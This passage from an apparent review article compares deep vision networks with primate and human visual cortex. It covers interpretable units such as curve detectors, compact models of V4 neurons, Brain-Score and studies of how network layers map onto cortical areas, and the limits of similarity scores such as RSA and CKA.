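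The researchers got clearer results by drawing curves of different orientations and radii, some of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The units tolerated a wide range of radii and mostly ignored colour and brightness, but changes in orientation or radius that people can barely see sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The units also responded a little to straight edges, so the researchers tested whether any shape with the right orientation would activate them. They drew angles made of two straight lines and gradually rounded the corner, and the responses grew as the angle became more like a curve.

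The label "curve detector" fits less well one layer up. Unit 406 in that layer looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles than for curves. Cammarata and colleagues use this unit as an example of how subjective such labels can be. Single units may also be too coarse a level of description. The ten curve detectors in the lower layer leave gaps at some orientations. Researchers later used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity down into a larger set of features, and found a curve detector for an orientation that no single unit had covered.

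### From tuning to weights

Everything described so far could be done with a biological neuron, given enough time, but the next step could not. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same group, traces the curve detectors back through the earlier layers. The first layers contain edge filters much like those in V1. Later layers combine these into lines and small curves, and then into larger curves. At each step, a detector has positive weights for the smaller pieces that lie along its preferred curve and match the curve's angle at that point. The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of the same arrangement, so explaining one explains most of the others.

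The researchers then tested this account by building a network of five layers and about 50,000 weights. One of them wrote a program that set the weights using only the group's rules, without copying any from InceptionV1. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did across a range of orientations and radii, though they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The new network shows that the described steps are enough to detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 takes those steps comes from reading its weights.

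Researchers on the project also tested the network by editing it. When they removed a unit that detects heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. This links the unit to the network's behavior, which a tuning curve can't do.

The label "curve detector" was useful here because it helped the researchers decide what to measure. Physiologists had already reported neurons that prefer curves and ways to test them with drawn stimuli. The network's weights added an explanation of how the preference arises and a way to check that explanation.

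### Units that compare sharp and blurred regions

Physiologists had no existing name for another group of units in InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units, in the layer before the ten curve detectors, that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side doesn't. In photographs they often fire where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, such as at the edge of a hummingbird's head. They can also fire where there is no object boundary, such as where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its smooth screen. The researchers confirmed the preference with drawn patterns in which they varied the angle of the border and the difference in detail between the two sides. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

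Judging by their weights, these units combine detectors for fine and coarse texture that have no preferred direction, rather than smaller detectors that already compare two sides. The tuning curves are compatible with either circuit, but for every unit the strongest inputs fall into the same two clusters, one responding to fine detail and the other to coarse patterns, mostly regardless of orientation. The direction comes only from where each cluster has positive and negative weights.

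In simplified form, a unit that prefers fine detail on the left works like this:

output = fine detail on left − fine detail on right + coarse pattern on right − coarse pattern on left

If the left side is fine and the right side coarse, the output is 1 + 1 = 2. If both sides are fine, it is 1 − 1 = 0. If the sides are swapped, it is −2, which rectification sets to 0. A uniform texture therefore gives an output of 0, however fine it is.

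Of the twenty units in the next layer with the largest weights from these units, eight help to detect boundaries, mostly between objects. These later units tend to respond regardless of which side is sharp. The researchers found detectors like the original units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 30 per cent of the way through the network. In AlexNet, the ResNet and another Inception network, the inputs to these detectors were also divided into fine and coarse detectors. The analysis leaves out the rectification between layers when it traces connections across more than one layer, so it only approximates the computation.

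Neurons with a related preference exist in mouse V1. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a closed-loop experiment to design and test sets of images that look different but all excite the same neuron. The neurons tolerated shifts in a fine texture in one part of the receptive field but needed a fixed coarse pattern in the other. The photographs that drove these neurons strongly often had an object boundary between the two parts.

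The resemblance is only partial. InceptionV1's detectors accept coarse patterns at any orientation on their blurred side, whereas the mouse neurons require a specific pattern. The circuits are also hard to compare. In a mouse data set that combines recordings with a map of the connections between neurons, the researchers found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that provided their input. This agrees with a hierarchy, but unlike a network's weights, it doesn't show which inputs carry fine detail and which carry coarse patterns.

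### Compact models of V4 neurons

Researchers can apply the same analysis to a model of the brain by fitting a network to neurons, as long as the network is small enough to interpret. Cowley, Stan and colleagues set out to build such models for V4 in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, a 2023 preprint that details the method. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in February 2026, as Diamond reported for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

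Cowley and colleagues recorded from three monkeys over 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in each session. They compressed their model in three steps.

1. They trained a large model on the recordings. It fed the middle-layer units of a ResNet-50 into many small networks and averaged their predictions. It had 60 million parameters.
2. They used the large model to predict each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs, and trained a network with five layers of 100 filters on these predictions.
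3. They removed the filters that contributed least and retrained the network, and stopped when its accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent.

The result was a separate compact model for each neuron, with a median of 164 filters per model. The table lists the median noise-corrected explained variance on held-out recordings.

| Model | Explained variance | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 units, weighted sum | 0.45 | about 500 times the compact model |
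| Large model | 0.60 | about 5,000 times the compact model |
| Compact model | 0.55 | about 12,000 parameters |

The second step was essential, because the small network overfitted and reached only 0.11 when the researchers trained it directly on the recordings. The large model's predictions gave the small network far more training examples than the monkeys could provide. A small network can therefore represent how a V4 neuron responds to these images, even though training on the recordings alone did not produce an accurate one.

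The researchers tested the compact models in later sessions on 78 neurons in two monkeys. The photographs that a model ranked highest, out of 500,000, evoked about 2.4 times the neuron's average response to random photographs. Images synthesised to drive the model evoked about 2.5 times the average. The models had predicted that the synthetic images would do much better than the photographs, so they overestimated responses to unnatural images. The researchers also altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the changes. Changes designed to raise the response increased it by 84 per cent on average, and changes designed to lower it reduced it by 33 per cent.

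The compact models had many filters in the first three layers and few in the last two. The early filters were similar from one neuron's model to the next, while the later ones differed. To test whether neurons could share the early layers, Cowley and colleagues built a single model of all the neurons. Ten shared filters in each of the first three layers were enough to beat the ResNet-50, and adding more than about 50 brought little further benefit. Du and colleagues' minimodels of V1 neurons showed a similar pattern.

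### How a model neuron detects small dots

One compact model responded most strongly to images with a few small dots, and Cowley and colleagues confirmed in separate tests that V4 contains neurons with this preference. The model had no filter with a positive centre and a negative surround of the right size, which would be an obvious way to detect a dot. To find the source of the preference, the researchers ablated one filter at a time by setting its weights to zero, then checked whether the model still preferred small dots to large ones.

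Removing a single filter in the fourth layer made the model respond almost equally to dots of all sizes. Removing any single filter in the third layer did not have this effect. The researchers then removed third-layer filters one after another, each time choosing the one that mattered least. They could remove 40 of the 54 before the model's size preference changed much. About ten filters produced most of that preference, and the researchers examined the six most important.

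Four of the six filters respond to the curved corners of a dot, one for each corner, and the other two have negative outputs for long edges. The model adds the filters' outputs at each position and then rectifies the sum. For illustration, suppose each corner filter outputs 1 at one position, and the sum has to exceed 2 to have any effect.

| Dot | Corner outputs | Long-edge filters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
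| Tiny | Weak, about 0.3 each | Near 0 | Sum of 1.2, no response |
| Small | All four land on the same position | Near 0 | Sum of 4, response of 2 |
| Large | Each lands on a different position | Strongly negative | Sums below 1, no response |

A small dot is therefore a place where four corners coincide without long edges. The preference for a particular size comes from the distance between the corners and can't be read from any single filter. The remaining filters in the third layer may have other uses, such as suppressing background texture.

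The label "dot detector" came from the neuron's preferred images, and it would have been the same if the model had used a centre-surround filter. The weights and ablations were needed to tell the two mechanisms apart, but they show only how the model works. V4 could produce the same responses with a different circuit, which is a limitation of any digital twin. Physiologists could test the proposed mechanism in V4. If a dot-selective neuron works this way, four curved corners without the rest of the dot should drive it when they are close together but not when they are moved apart.

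## Surveys of many models and the matching of layers to areas

A good fit between one network and a few neurons may depend on peculiarities of either. Researchers have therefore compared dozens of networks with several visual areas at once, to test whether the order of a network's layers follows the order of the areas and whether networks that recognise objects better are also better models of the cortex. The two orders match loosely, but better recognition has not produced better models of V1 or V2.

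### From early layers to late areas

The 2014 macaque study had already found this order for V4 and IT. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) extended the comparison to people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Lower layers of the network corresponded to V1, V2 and V3, and deeper layers to V4 and the object-responsive cortex beyond it.

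In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) moved a small window across the whole cortical surface instead of choosing areas in advance. They used RSA to compare the activity inside the window with each of a network's eight layers. The low layers matched only the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, while the high layers matched regions further forward in both the ventral pathway and the dorsal pathway, which runs up towards the parietal lobe. A match with a high layer therefore doesn't show that an area is ventral.

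Even when layers match areas in the expected order, the best layer can be only slightly better than its neighbours. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* compared the layers of a network trained to classify objects with electrode recordings from macaque V4 and IT. The third pooling layer fitted V4 best, and a convolutional layer much nearer the top fitted IT best. For the rest of the study, however, the researchers used a neighbouring fully connected layer to represent IT, because it fitted about as well and had fewer units.

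The order in which layers match visual areas also depends on what the network has learned, and depth alone does not produce it. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks, and tested them on neurons in macaque V1 and V4. After accounting for image scale, the researchers found that the best layer for V4 was deeper than the best layer for V1 in most of the networks. The two areas matched the same layer in networks trained to find two-dimensional edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points, and in an untrained network.

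### One layer per area

Most large comparisons now use the Brain-Score platform. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Brain-Score*, giving each network a single score. According to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, that score was the mean of three scores, for V4, IT and behaviour. V1 and V2 did not count towards it. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) argued for collecting experiments from many laboratories into suites of such tests, and the platform has since added recordings from V1 and V2.

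The comparison uses one layer from each network for each area. According to the documentation of BERG's *brainscore vision*, a tool that simulates neural responses with models from the platform, the person who submits a network names the layer that best predicts each area, and a regression then maps that layer's units to the recordings.

Scoring each area by its best layer makes networks of very different depth comparable, but it discards most of the layer profile. Suppose that four successive layers of one network predict V1 with scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, and that the layers of another score 0.38, 0.39, 0.40 and 0.39. Both networks get 0.40 for V1, although only the first has a distinct V1-like stage. In the second, V1-like features persist through every layer. A network's best V1 layer could also be deeper than its best V4 layer without lowering its score.

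### Recognition accuracy and the early areas

Among the 69 networks in Brain-Score's first results, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to score higher as models of the brain, although the relation weakened among networks with at least 70 per cent accuracy.

*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* plotted the accuracy of a wide variety of networks from the platform against their scores for behaviour and for each of three visual areas.

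| Score | Relation to ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Match with human recognition behaviour | Positive (r = 0.57) |
| Prediction of IT neurons | Positive but weaker, and declining above 70 per cent accuracy |
| Prediction of V1 and V2 neurons | None, or slightly negative |

The relation with behaviour is unsurprising, because people assigned the labels that the networks learn. The relation with IT is also plausible, since a weighted sum of IT neurons can partly account for how monkeys and people recognise objects. V1 and V2 are much further from the labels, so training on labels may not constrain the early layers enough. The researchers trained LCL-V2 one layer at a time for this reason.

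Although the plot includes many networks, its V1 and V2 scores both come from the anaesthetised macaques that viewed textures and spectrally matched noise. It therefore shows only that accuracy doesn't help a network predict responses to those images. The scans of human V1 provide similar evidence for photographs, since HMAX did as well as modern networks in that study.

Adversarial training has raised V1 and V2 scores more reliably than higher accuracy has. The same analysis found that adversarially trained networks were the best deep models of V1 on the platform, and the best of V2 apart from LCL-V2. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1*, cited in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), reports that more robust networks predict V1 responses better and match V1 more closely in the stripe widths that units prefer and in how a population's variance is spread over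 its dimensions. A network that must ignore tiny pixel changes cannot rely on very fine patterns, which may explain the shift in preferred stripe width. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs and takes much more computation.

*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network trained to predict the immediate future of its visual input. Its units divided into simple and complex types in proportions like those in macaque V1 and V2, and they showed surround suppression that depended on the network's feedback connections. The network also matched recordings from mouse visual cortex more closely than the other models tested, which had learned from other general principles.

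Surveys with fMRI suggest that architecture is not the deciding factor in how well a network matches visual cortex. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared nine networks with human scans in 2021 and found that all of them predicted IT well after training and feature reweighting. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) summarise two later surveys in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that very different architectures scored alike and that the variety of training images had the most consistent effect. Sartzetaki and colleagues found that networks trained on video matched early visual areas best, while the match to later areas depended more on whether the network had learned the meaning of its input.

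Training also affects which area a network's last layer resembles. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang et al., 2024) found that the last layer of networks trained on ImageNet labels matched areas in the middle of the visual system, not at the top. The last layers of DINOv2, which learns without labels, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, matched no area in particular. The rule that the last layer corresponds to IT thus comes from a small family of networks.

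### Scoring the hierarchy

In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) measured the order directly. They used fMRI data from three people who had viewed 1,250 photographs. They divided the ventral pathway into V1, V2, V3, V4 and one large region for everything beyond V4, and numbered these areas from 1 to 5. They then did the following for each network.

1. They sampled 1,000 units from each layer and predicted each unit's activity from the voxels of each area in turn.
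2. They labelled each unit with the area that predicted it best, and dropped units that no area predicted reliably (about 43 per cent on average).
3. They calculated the rank correlation between a unit's layer and its area.

They repeated the procedure in the other direction, labelling each voxel with the layer that predicted it best, and averaged the two correlations. To treat deep and shallow networks alike, they always used five layers: the first, the last and three chosen at random from those in between.

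Suppose we test two units from each of three layers. If their best-matching areas are V1 and V1 in the first layer, V1 and V2 in the second, and V2 and V2 in the third, the rank correlation between layer and area is 0.82. If every layer has one V1 unit and one V2 unit, the correlation is 0, even though each unit has a clear match.

Nonaka and colleagues tested 29 networks trained on ImageNet. They estimated an upper limit of 0.59 on the score by predicting each person's voxels from the other people's.

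| Network | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|
| CORnet-R (recurrent) | 0.44 |
| AlexNet | 0.42 |
| Inception-v1 | 0.27 |
| NASNet-Large | 0.17 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.14 |

The score fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.73 across the 29 networks. In AlexNet, the best-matching area moved steadily from V1 to V4 and beyond as the layers got deeper. In ResNet-152, it alternated between V1 and V3 through most of the network. The researchers attribute this to skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and so preserve V1-like features in deep layers. Inception-v1 applies filters of several sizes side by side, so each layer contains units that resemble different areas.

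Networks with fully connected layers near the top, where every unit receives input from the whole image, scored much higher than those without. To test whether the larger input area was the cause, the researchers widened the filters of one late layer in an otherwise fixed network, and the score rose with filter width. Receptive field size seems to matter here as it does in V1. Untrained copies of most networks scored lower than the trained ones.

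The decline with accuracy is less secure than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. The correlation was −0.72 when the researchers labelled units by area but only −0.47 when they labelled voxels by layer. The score also depends on a conventional map of the areas. When the researchers instead divided the same stretch of cortex along a gradient of resting-state activity, the scores of all the networks dropped to almost zero.

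They also scored single areas using the same scans. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have better regression scores for V4 (r = 0.76) and for the large region beyond it (r = 0.68). With RSA, the correlation for the large region was negative (r = −0.57). A survey can therefore find that networks with better recognition are more similar to the higher areas or less similar, depending on the measure. Nonaka and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

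### Networks fitted to human areas

If accurately predicting brain activity required a hierarchy, a network free to learn any arrangement should learn one. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested this with networks trained to predict activity in human V1 to V4. They used recordings from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a high-resolution scanner.

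The researchers trained two kinds of twin. The single-branch network predicted voxel responses in all four areas from one shared stack of layers. The multi-branch network had a separate stack for each area, and each stack was trained independently. In both networks, the readout for each voxel could use every layer. The researchers also fitted readouts to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

St-Yves and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "hierarchy". In a compositional hierarchy, later areas need more nonlinear steps than earlier ones. In an entailment hierarchy, later areas are built from the features of earlier ones. In an integration hierarchy, later areas simply pool over more of the image.

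They tested the compositional kind by measuring how much of a model's accuracy depended on the lower half of its layers. For the entailment kind, they froze a stack trained on one area and fitted a new readout to predict another. If V4 is built from V1's features, the V4 stack should predict V1 well, but the V1 stack should predict V4 poorly. Their index is 1 when the transfer works only from later to earlier areas and 0 when it works equally well in both directions.

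| Model | Share of accuracy only the lower layers provide, V1 | The same share, V4 | Entailment index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | about 60% | about 30% | 1.0 |
| Single-branch twin | about 60% | about 30% | 0.9 |
| Multi-branch twin | about 75% | above 90% | 0.3 |

The multi-branch twin learned neither of these hierarchies, yet it predicted V1, V2 and V3 as well as the single-branch twin did and predicted 68 per cent of the V4 voxels better. Both twins showed the third kind of hierarchy, in which receptive fields grow from V1 to V4. The researchers suspect that in a network with only one stack, this growth forces the other two kinds to appear. Units have larger receptive fields only in deeper layers, so a model of V4 has to use those layers whether or not predicting V4 requires the extra nonlinear steps.

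This weakens the gradient as evidence of how the cortex builds its responses, but it doesn't show that the cortex lacks a hierarchy. The multi-branch network is plainly wrong as a diagram of the brain, since removing its V1 branch would not affect its V2 branch, whereas V2 falls silent when experimenters inactivate V1. Averaged over an area, the twins also accounted for only 37 to 78 per cent of the explainable variance, so a hierarchy might still be needed to predict the rest.

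### Putting brain activity into a network

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a stricter test. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, activity from that area should be able to replace the layer's activity. They learned a weighted sum that translates brain activity into the activity of one VGG16 layer. For new images, they replaced the layer's activity with the translated activity and used the remaining layers to classify the object.

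In two human fMRI data sets, activity from every area drove the network to correct answers more often than chance. Every area, even V1, did best when its activity replaced that of a late layer. In a third data set, of spikes from macaque V4 and IT, both areas again matched late layers best. The conventional method gave the usual pattern for the same macaque recordings, with V4 fitting earlier layers than IT.

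Sexton and Love's explanation is that IT sends information about the object's category back to earlier areas. They divided the macaque spikes into 10-millisecond steps and tested whether past activity in V4 helped to predict activity in IT, and vice versa. For overall firing, V4 led IT. For the activity that drove the network towards the right answer, IT led V4 at first, and later each helped to predict the other.

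The main reason to doubt the V1 result is that the activity of an early layer is harder to predict from fMRI data than that of a late layer. Most units in the first layer of VGG16 depend on detail far finer than a voxel, while a late layer needs only enough information to tell categories apart. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence should hold despite this difficulty, and that the network tends to remove added noise in later stages instead of amplifying it. They also show that early layers can perform best when the replacement activity comes from an image instead of a brain. These replies rule out a general bias towards late layers, but poor data from V1 could still produce one. The result is evidence that the fMRI signal from V1, which is slow enough to include feedback, contains category information. It is weak evidence against a match between V1 neurons and early layers,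 and the study had no single-neuron data from V1 or V2.

### Fine timing and scalp recordings

fMRI adds up several seconds of activity, so the layer that best fits an area is an average over everything the area does in that time. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, examined much shorter intervals. They recorded from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques at once, with electrodes that pick up the pooled electrical activity of many neurons, while the animals viewed 1,000 photographs.

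One study found two moments at which activity in V4 helped to predict activity in IT. V4 activity 46 milliseconds after the image appeared predicted IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at about 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at about 120. Physiologists usually average over both moments and call them a single feedforward pass. The IT activity predicted from the earlier signal resembled the early layers of a ResNet-18, and the activity predicted from the later signal resembled its late layers. The matching layers thus changed within about 50 milliseconds, so a label such as "the IT layer" applies only to the time window used to find it.

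Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp and also has fine time resolution. Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, used EEG from ten people to compare eight networks layer by layer. They fitted each layer to responses to 16,540 photographs and tested it on 200 others. The six convolutional networks all peaked early.

| Network | Best layer | Correlation with EEG |
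|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Second pooling | 0.654 |
| ResNet-50 | Second block | 0.653 |
| VGG16 | Second pooling | 0.646 |
| CORnet-S | The layer named "V2" | 0.636 |

The deepest layers of all six networks did worse. CORnet-S has four stages that its designers named V1, V2, V4 and IT, and its "IT" stage dropped as much as the top layers of any other network. A ResNet-50 trained without labels had almost the same profile as the ordinary one. Two vision transformers, which are built on self-attention, still matched well in their deeper layers, as long as the researchers used the activity for every image patch.

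Baghel and colleagues attribute the deep layers' lower correlations to training on categories, which they think makes convolutional networks discard information that the brain keeps. Their scoring method may also contribute. They took each layer's highest correlation at any moment, and the whole-network scores peaked at about 112 to 117 milliseconds, when early visual responses dominate the signal at the back of the head. A deep layer that matched only the weaker later activity would have a lower peak for that reason alone.

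The broad gradient nonetheless reappears in recent fMRI work. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used RSA to compare 37 vision and language models with scans of eight people viewing natural scenes. For the vision models, V1 to V4 matched the shallowest layers, and an area on the side of the brain that responds to people and animals matched the deepest. The underside of the temporal lobe, which responds to scenes, matched layers throughout the network about equally well, so assigning it a single best layer would be misleading.

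### Testing an area's relations to other areas

Höfling and colleagues investigated why so many different networks get the same score, and whether a stricter criterion could distinguish them. They used fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips, 1,000 for fitting and 102 for testing, and divided the visual cortex into 19 areas.

They tested 47 models, 26 of which were copies of ResNet-50, each trained on a different task with the same four million images of indoor scenes. The others included convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with and without labels, models trained to match pictures to captions, and several video models. For each model and area, the researchers chose from up to 15 layers the one that scored best on the fitting clips and reported its score on the test clips, once with RSA and once with linear predictivity.

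V-JEPA 2, a family of video models that learn without labels by predicting missing parts of a clip, scored highest overall. Models with little in common came close behind, including a ResNet-50 trained on captions and a transformer trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. The researchers repeatedly resampled their ten participants with replacement and averaged the top model's scores each time. They counted a model as tied with the top one if its own average fell within the middle 95 per cent of these values. Most areas had several tied models. Ten people give a wide interval, so a larger group would probably break some of the ties.

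They also used one person's activity in an area to predict another's. With linear predictivity, the best models did as well as another person's brain or better in almost every area, so this measure could not rank them. RSA could. The largest V-JEPA 2 model reached 0.57 of the similarity between two people in V1 and 0.64 in V2. Three versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels, on ImageNet without labels and on captions, scored almost the same in V1, at 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33. But comparing one person with another gives a low benchmark, because both scans are noisy. Comparing each person with the average of the other nine gives a much higher one.

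Höfling and colleagues then looked at how well a layer predicts other areas. A good model of V1 should match V1 well, V2 somewhat less, and areas far up the pathway poorly, because one person's V1 matches the areas of another person's brain in this way. They call this list of scores an alignment pattern, and they judge a model by correlating its pattern with the pattern found between people. In the invented example below, both models have the same score for V1.

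| Source of the prediction | V1 | V2 | V4 | Lateral occipital area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 of another person | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Layer of model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Layer of model B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Model A is a weaker copy of V1. Model B predicts everything about equally well, so we can learn little about V1 in particular from its good V1 score.

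The patterns were very similar from person to person within an area and differed between areas. Because the activity used for prediction and the activity being predicted always came from different people, the patterns cannot reflect momentary fluctuations in one person's brain. For six areas, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the density of nerve fibres between areas, measured in 1,065 other people, more closely than expected by chance.

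No model reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. The models with the highest ordinary scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns, and V-JEPA 2 reproduced the patterns poorly for most areas. Requiring a model to be equivalent to the best on both criteria left few candidates for most areas and excluded V-JEPA 2 from most of them.

Like the old criterion, the new one starts from a single best layer per area. Both also compare a layer with fMRI signals averaged over a clip, so a model could reproduce the pattern and still differ from the cortex in how single neurons respond. But the new criterion recovers information that the one-layer-per-area procedure discards, and it works with any measure of similarity.

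### Telling V1 from V2

Most of the evidence for an ordered match between layers and areas concerns large steps, such as from V1 to V4 or from V4 to IT. V1 and V2 are much harder to tell apart, and how they separate depends on the kind of recording.

fMRI can locate both areas in a living person and measure them at once, and it shows that receptive fields are larger in V2. It can also show that a model suits one area better than the other. In Höfling and colleagues' data, a ResNet-50 trained to estimate the layout of rooms reached 0.17 of the similarity between people in V1 but only 0.03 in V2. What it can't show is how the neurons inside a voxel divide the work. If every neuron in a V2 voxel slightly preferred naturalistic texture, the signal could be the same as if half of them preferred it strongly and the rest not at all. In the first case the right comparison for a network is the average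 unit of a layer, and in the second it is a subset.

EEG cannot separate V1 from V2 in this kind of study. Baghel and colleagues used 17 electrodes at the back of the head, and each picks up a mixture of signals from V1, V2 and their neighbours. Timing can't separate the two areas either, because V2 starts to respond only about 10 milliseconds after V1 and the data had one sample every 10 milliseconds. The peak at CORnet-S's "V2" layer is therefore not evidence about V2.

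Single-neuron recordings come from known areas, and they are the only data here that show how preferences vary from cell to cell. However, they cover few cells, and the results depend on the images. With photographs, the recent macaque recordings from V1 to IT did not separate V1 from V2 by network layer. Naturalistic textures and matched noise do separate them, but even then a network can get much of its V2 score from V1 features, as the hand-made V1 model did.

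## What a similarity score can and cannot show about computation

A fixed model of V1 explains nearly 30 per cent of the variance in V2 responses, so a network can predict V2 neurons fairly well without whatever operations set V2 apart from V1. Concluding that a layer computes what V2 computes because it predicts V2 responses requires two assumptions. The first is that its predictions would also hold for images very different from the test images. The second is that two systems with matching responses produce them through the same operations. Researchers have built counterexamples to both assumptions.

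### Two networks with the same score

Suppose an image has two properties, the contrast of its vertical stripes (x1) and the contrast of its horizontal stripes (x2). Network P has one unit for each property. Network Q has one unit that outputs x1 + x2 and another that outputs x1 − x2. A neuron fires in proportion to x1 and ignores x2.

| Image | P, first unit (x1) | P, second unit (x2) | Q, first unit (x1 + x2) | Q, second unit (x1 − x2) | Neuron |
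|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical stripes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Regression predicts the neuron perfectly from either network, because the neuron's response, x1, equals the first unit of P and half the sum of Q's two units, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. RSA with Euclidean distance cannot distinguish the networks either. Every distance in Q is √2 times the corresponding distance in P, so the two lists of distances have a correlation of exactly 1. For example, vertical and horizontal stripes are √2 apart in P and 2 apart in Q.

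Yet no unit in Q has the neuron's tuning. Q's first unit responds equally to both orientations. The second prefers vertical stripes, but its response drops to zero when horizontal stripes are laid over them. Physiologists call this effect cross-orientation suppression, which the neuron does not show.

The score does mean that any later stage that takes weighted sums can extract the same quantities from P as from Q. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* proves a general version of this for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure closely related to RSA. CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree, averaged over many possible readout tasks.

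Rectification partly breaks the equivalence. If Q's units cannot go below zero, the second unit gives 0 instead of −1 for horizontal stripes, and the best weighted sum explains only 83 per cent of the neuron's variance over the four images. Regression on rectified units is therefore somewhat sensitive to how a layer divides information among its units. But a loss of 17 percentage points could as easily come from noise or too few images, and nobody could tell the cause from the score alone.

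### Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct model of V2, so recordings cannot show whether the highest-scoring model is the correct one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used a network in place of the brain. Their six architectures were AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each served in turn as the target. They recorded the responses of 3,000 sampled units per target layer to 3,200 images of synthetic objects, and tested which of the six architectures predicted those responses best. The candidate with the target's architecture usually came from a separate training run with different starting weights. This test was easier than any with real neurons, because the responses contained no noise and the correct architecture was always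 among the candidates.

The target's own architecture had the highest median regression score for most target layers, but another architecture scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When ResNet18 was the target, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, which would have led a researcher to infer recurrent connections in a network that has none. CKA always ranked the target's own architecture first, though some others scored nearly as high.

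The researchers then removed the exact architecture from the list and tested whether scores could at least identify its family, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. When the target was a ResNet34, the two families' regression scores were statistically indistinguishable for six of its layers, and their CKA scores were for seven.

The choice of images mattered too, and the result is awkward for V1 and V2. Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

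index = (score of the right architecture − average score of the others) ÷ (sum of the two)

Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give an index of 0.09. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher index values than the textures and matched noise that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, even for the early layers of the targets. The texture set had only 135 images while the others had about 3,000, so the lower values may be partly due to the number of images rather than their content. The index also rose with depth, so the early layers, which researchers usually match to V1 and V2, were the hardest to identify.

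AlexNet predicted macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The comparison is loose because the two scores come from different targets, but if the brain score is as high as the score against a second AlexNet, even a high score can hardly show that the brain shares AlexNet's architecture.

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested model comparison with realistic noise. They used 4.5 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three photographs. They fitted 20 vision networks to these choices by reweighting and mixing the units of each network's final layer. They then used one fitted network at a time to simulate the choices, with as much randomness as people show, and fitted all 20 networks to the simulated data from scratch. If prediction accuracy identifies the right model, the network that generated the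 data should predict them best.

The network that generated the data won in fewer than 20 per cent of simulations with a few thousand choices, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80 per cent with 4.2 million. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic, and one network, a ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions, repeatedly won on data that others had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. The mixing step seems to cause the errors, because the networks whose geometry had to change most to fit human choices were the hardest to identify. With less mixing, the right network won more often, but all the networks predicted people's choices less well.

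Avitan and Golan caution that the trade-off may be milder or more severe for neural recordings. The regressions used in V1 are flexible, since the fit for a single neuron can have 25,600 weights. In a real experiment, the brain is not among the candidate models, so none of them is the right answer.

### Same function, different representation

The change from P to Q is an instance of a general fact about networks. Take a network with two layers of weights and no rectification:

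hidden activity = W1 × input

output = W2 × hidden activity

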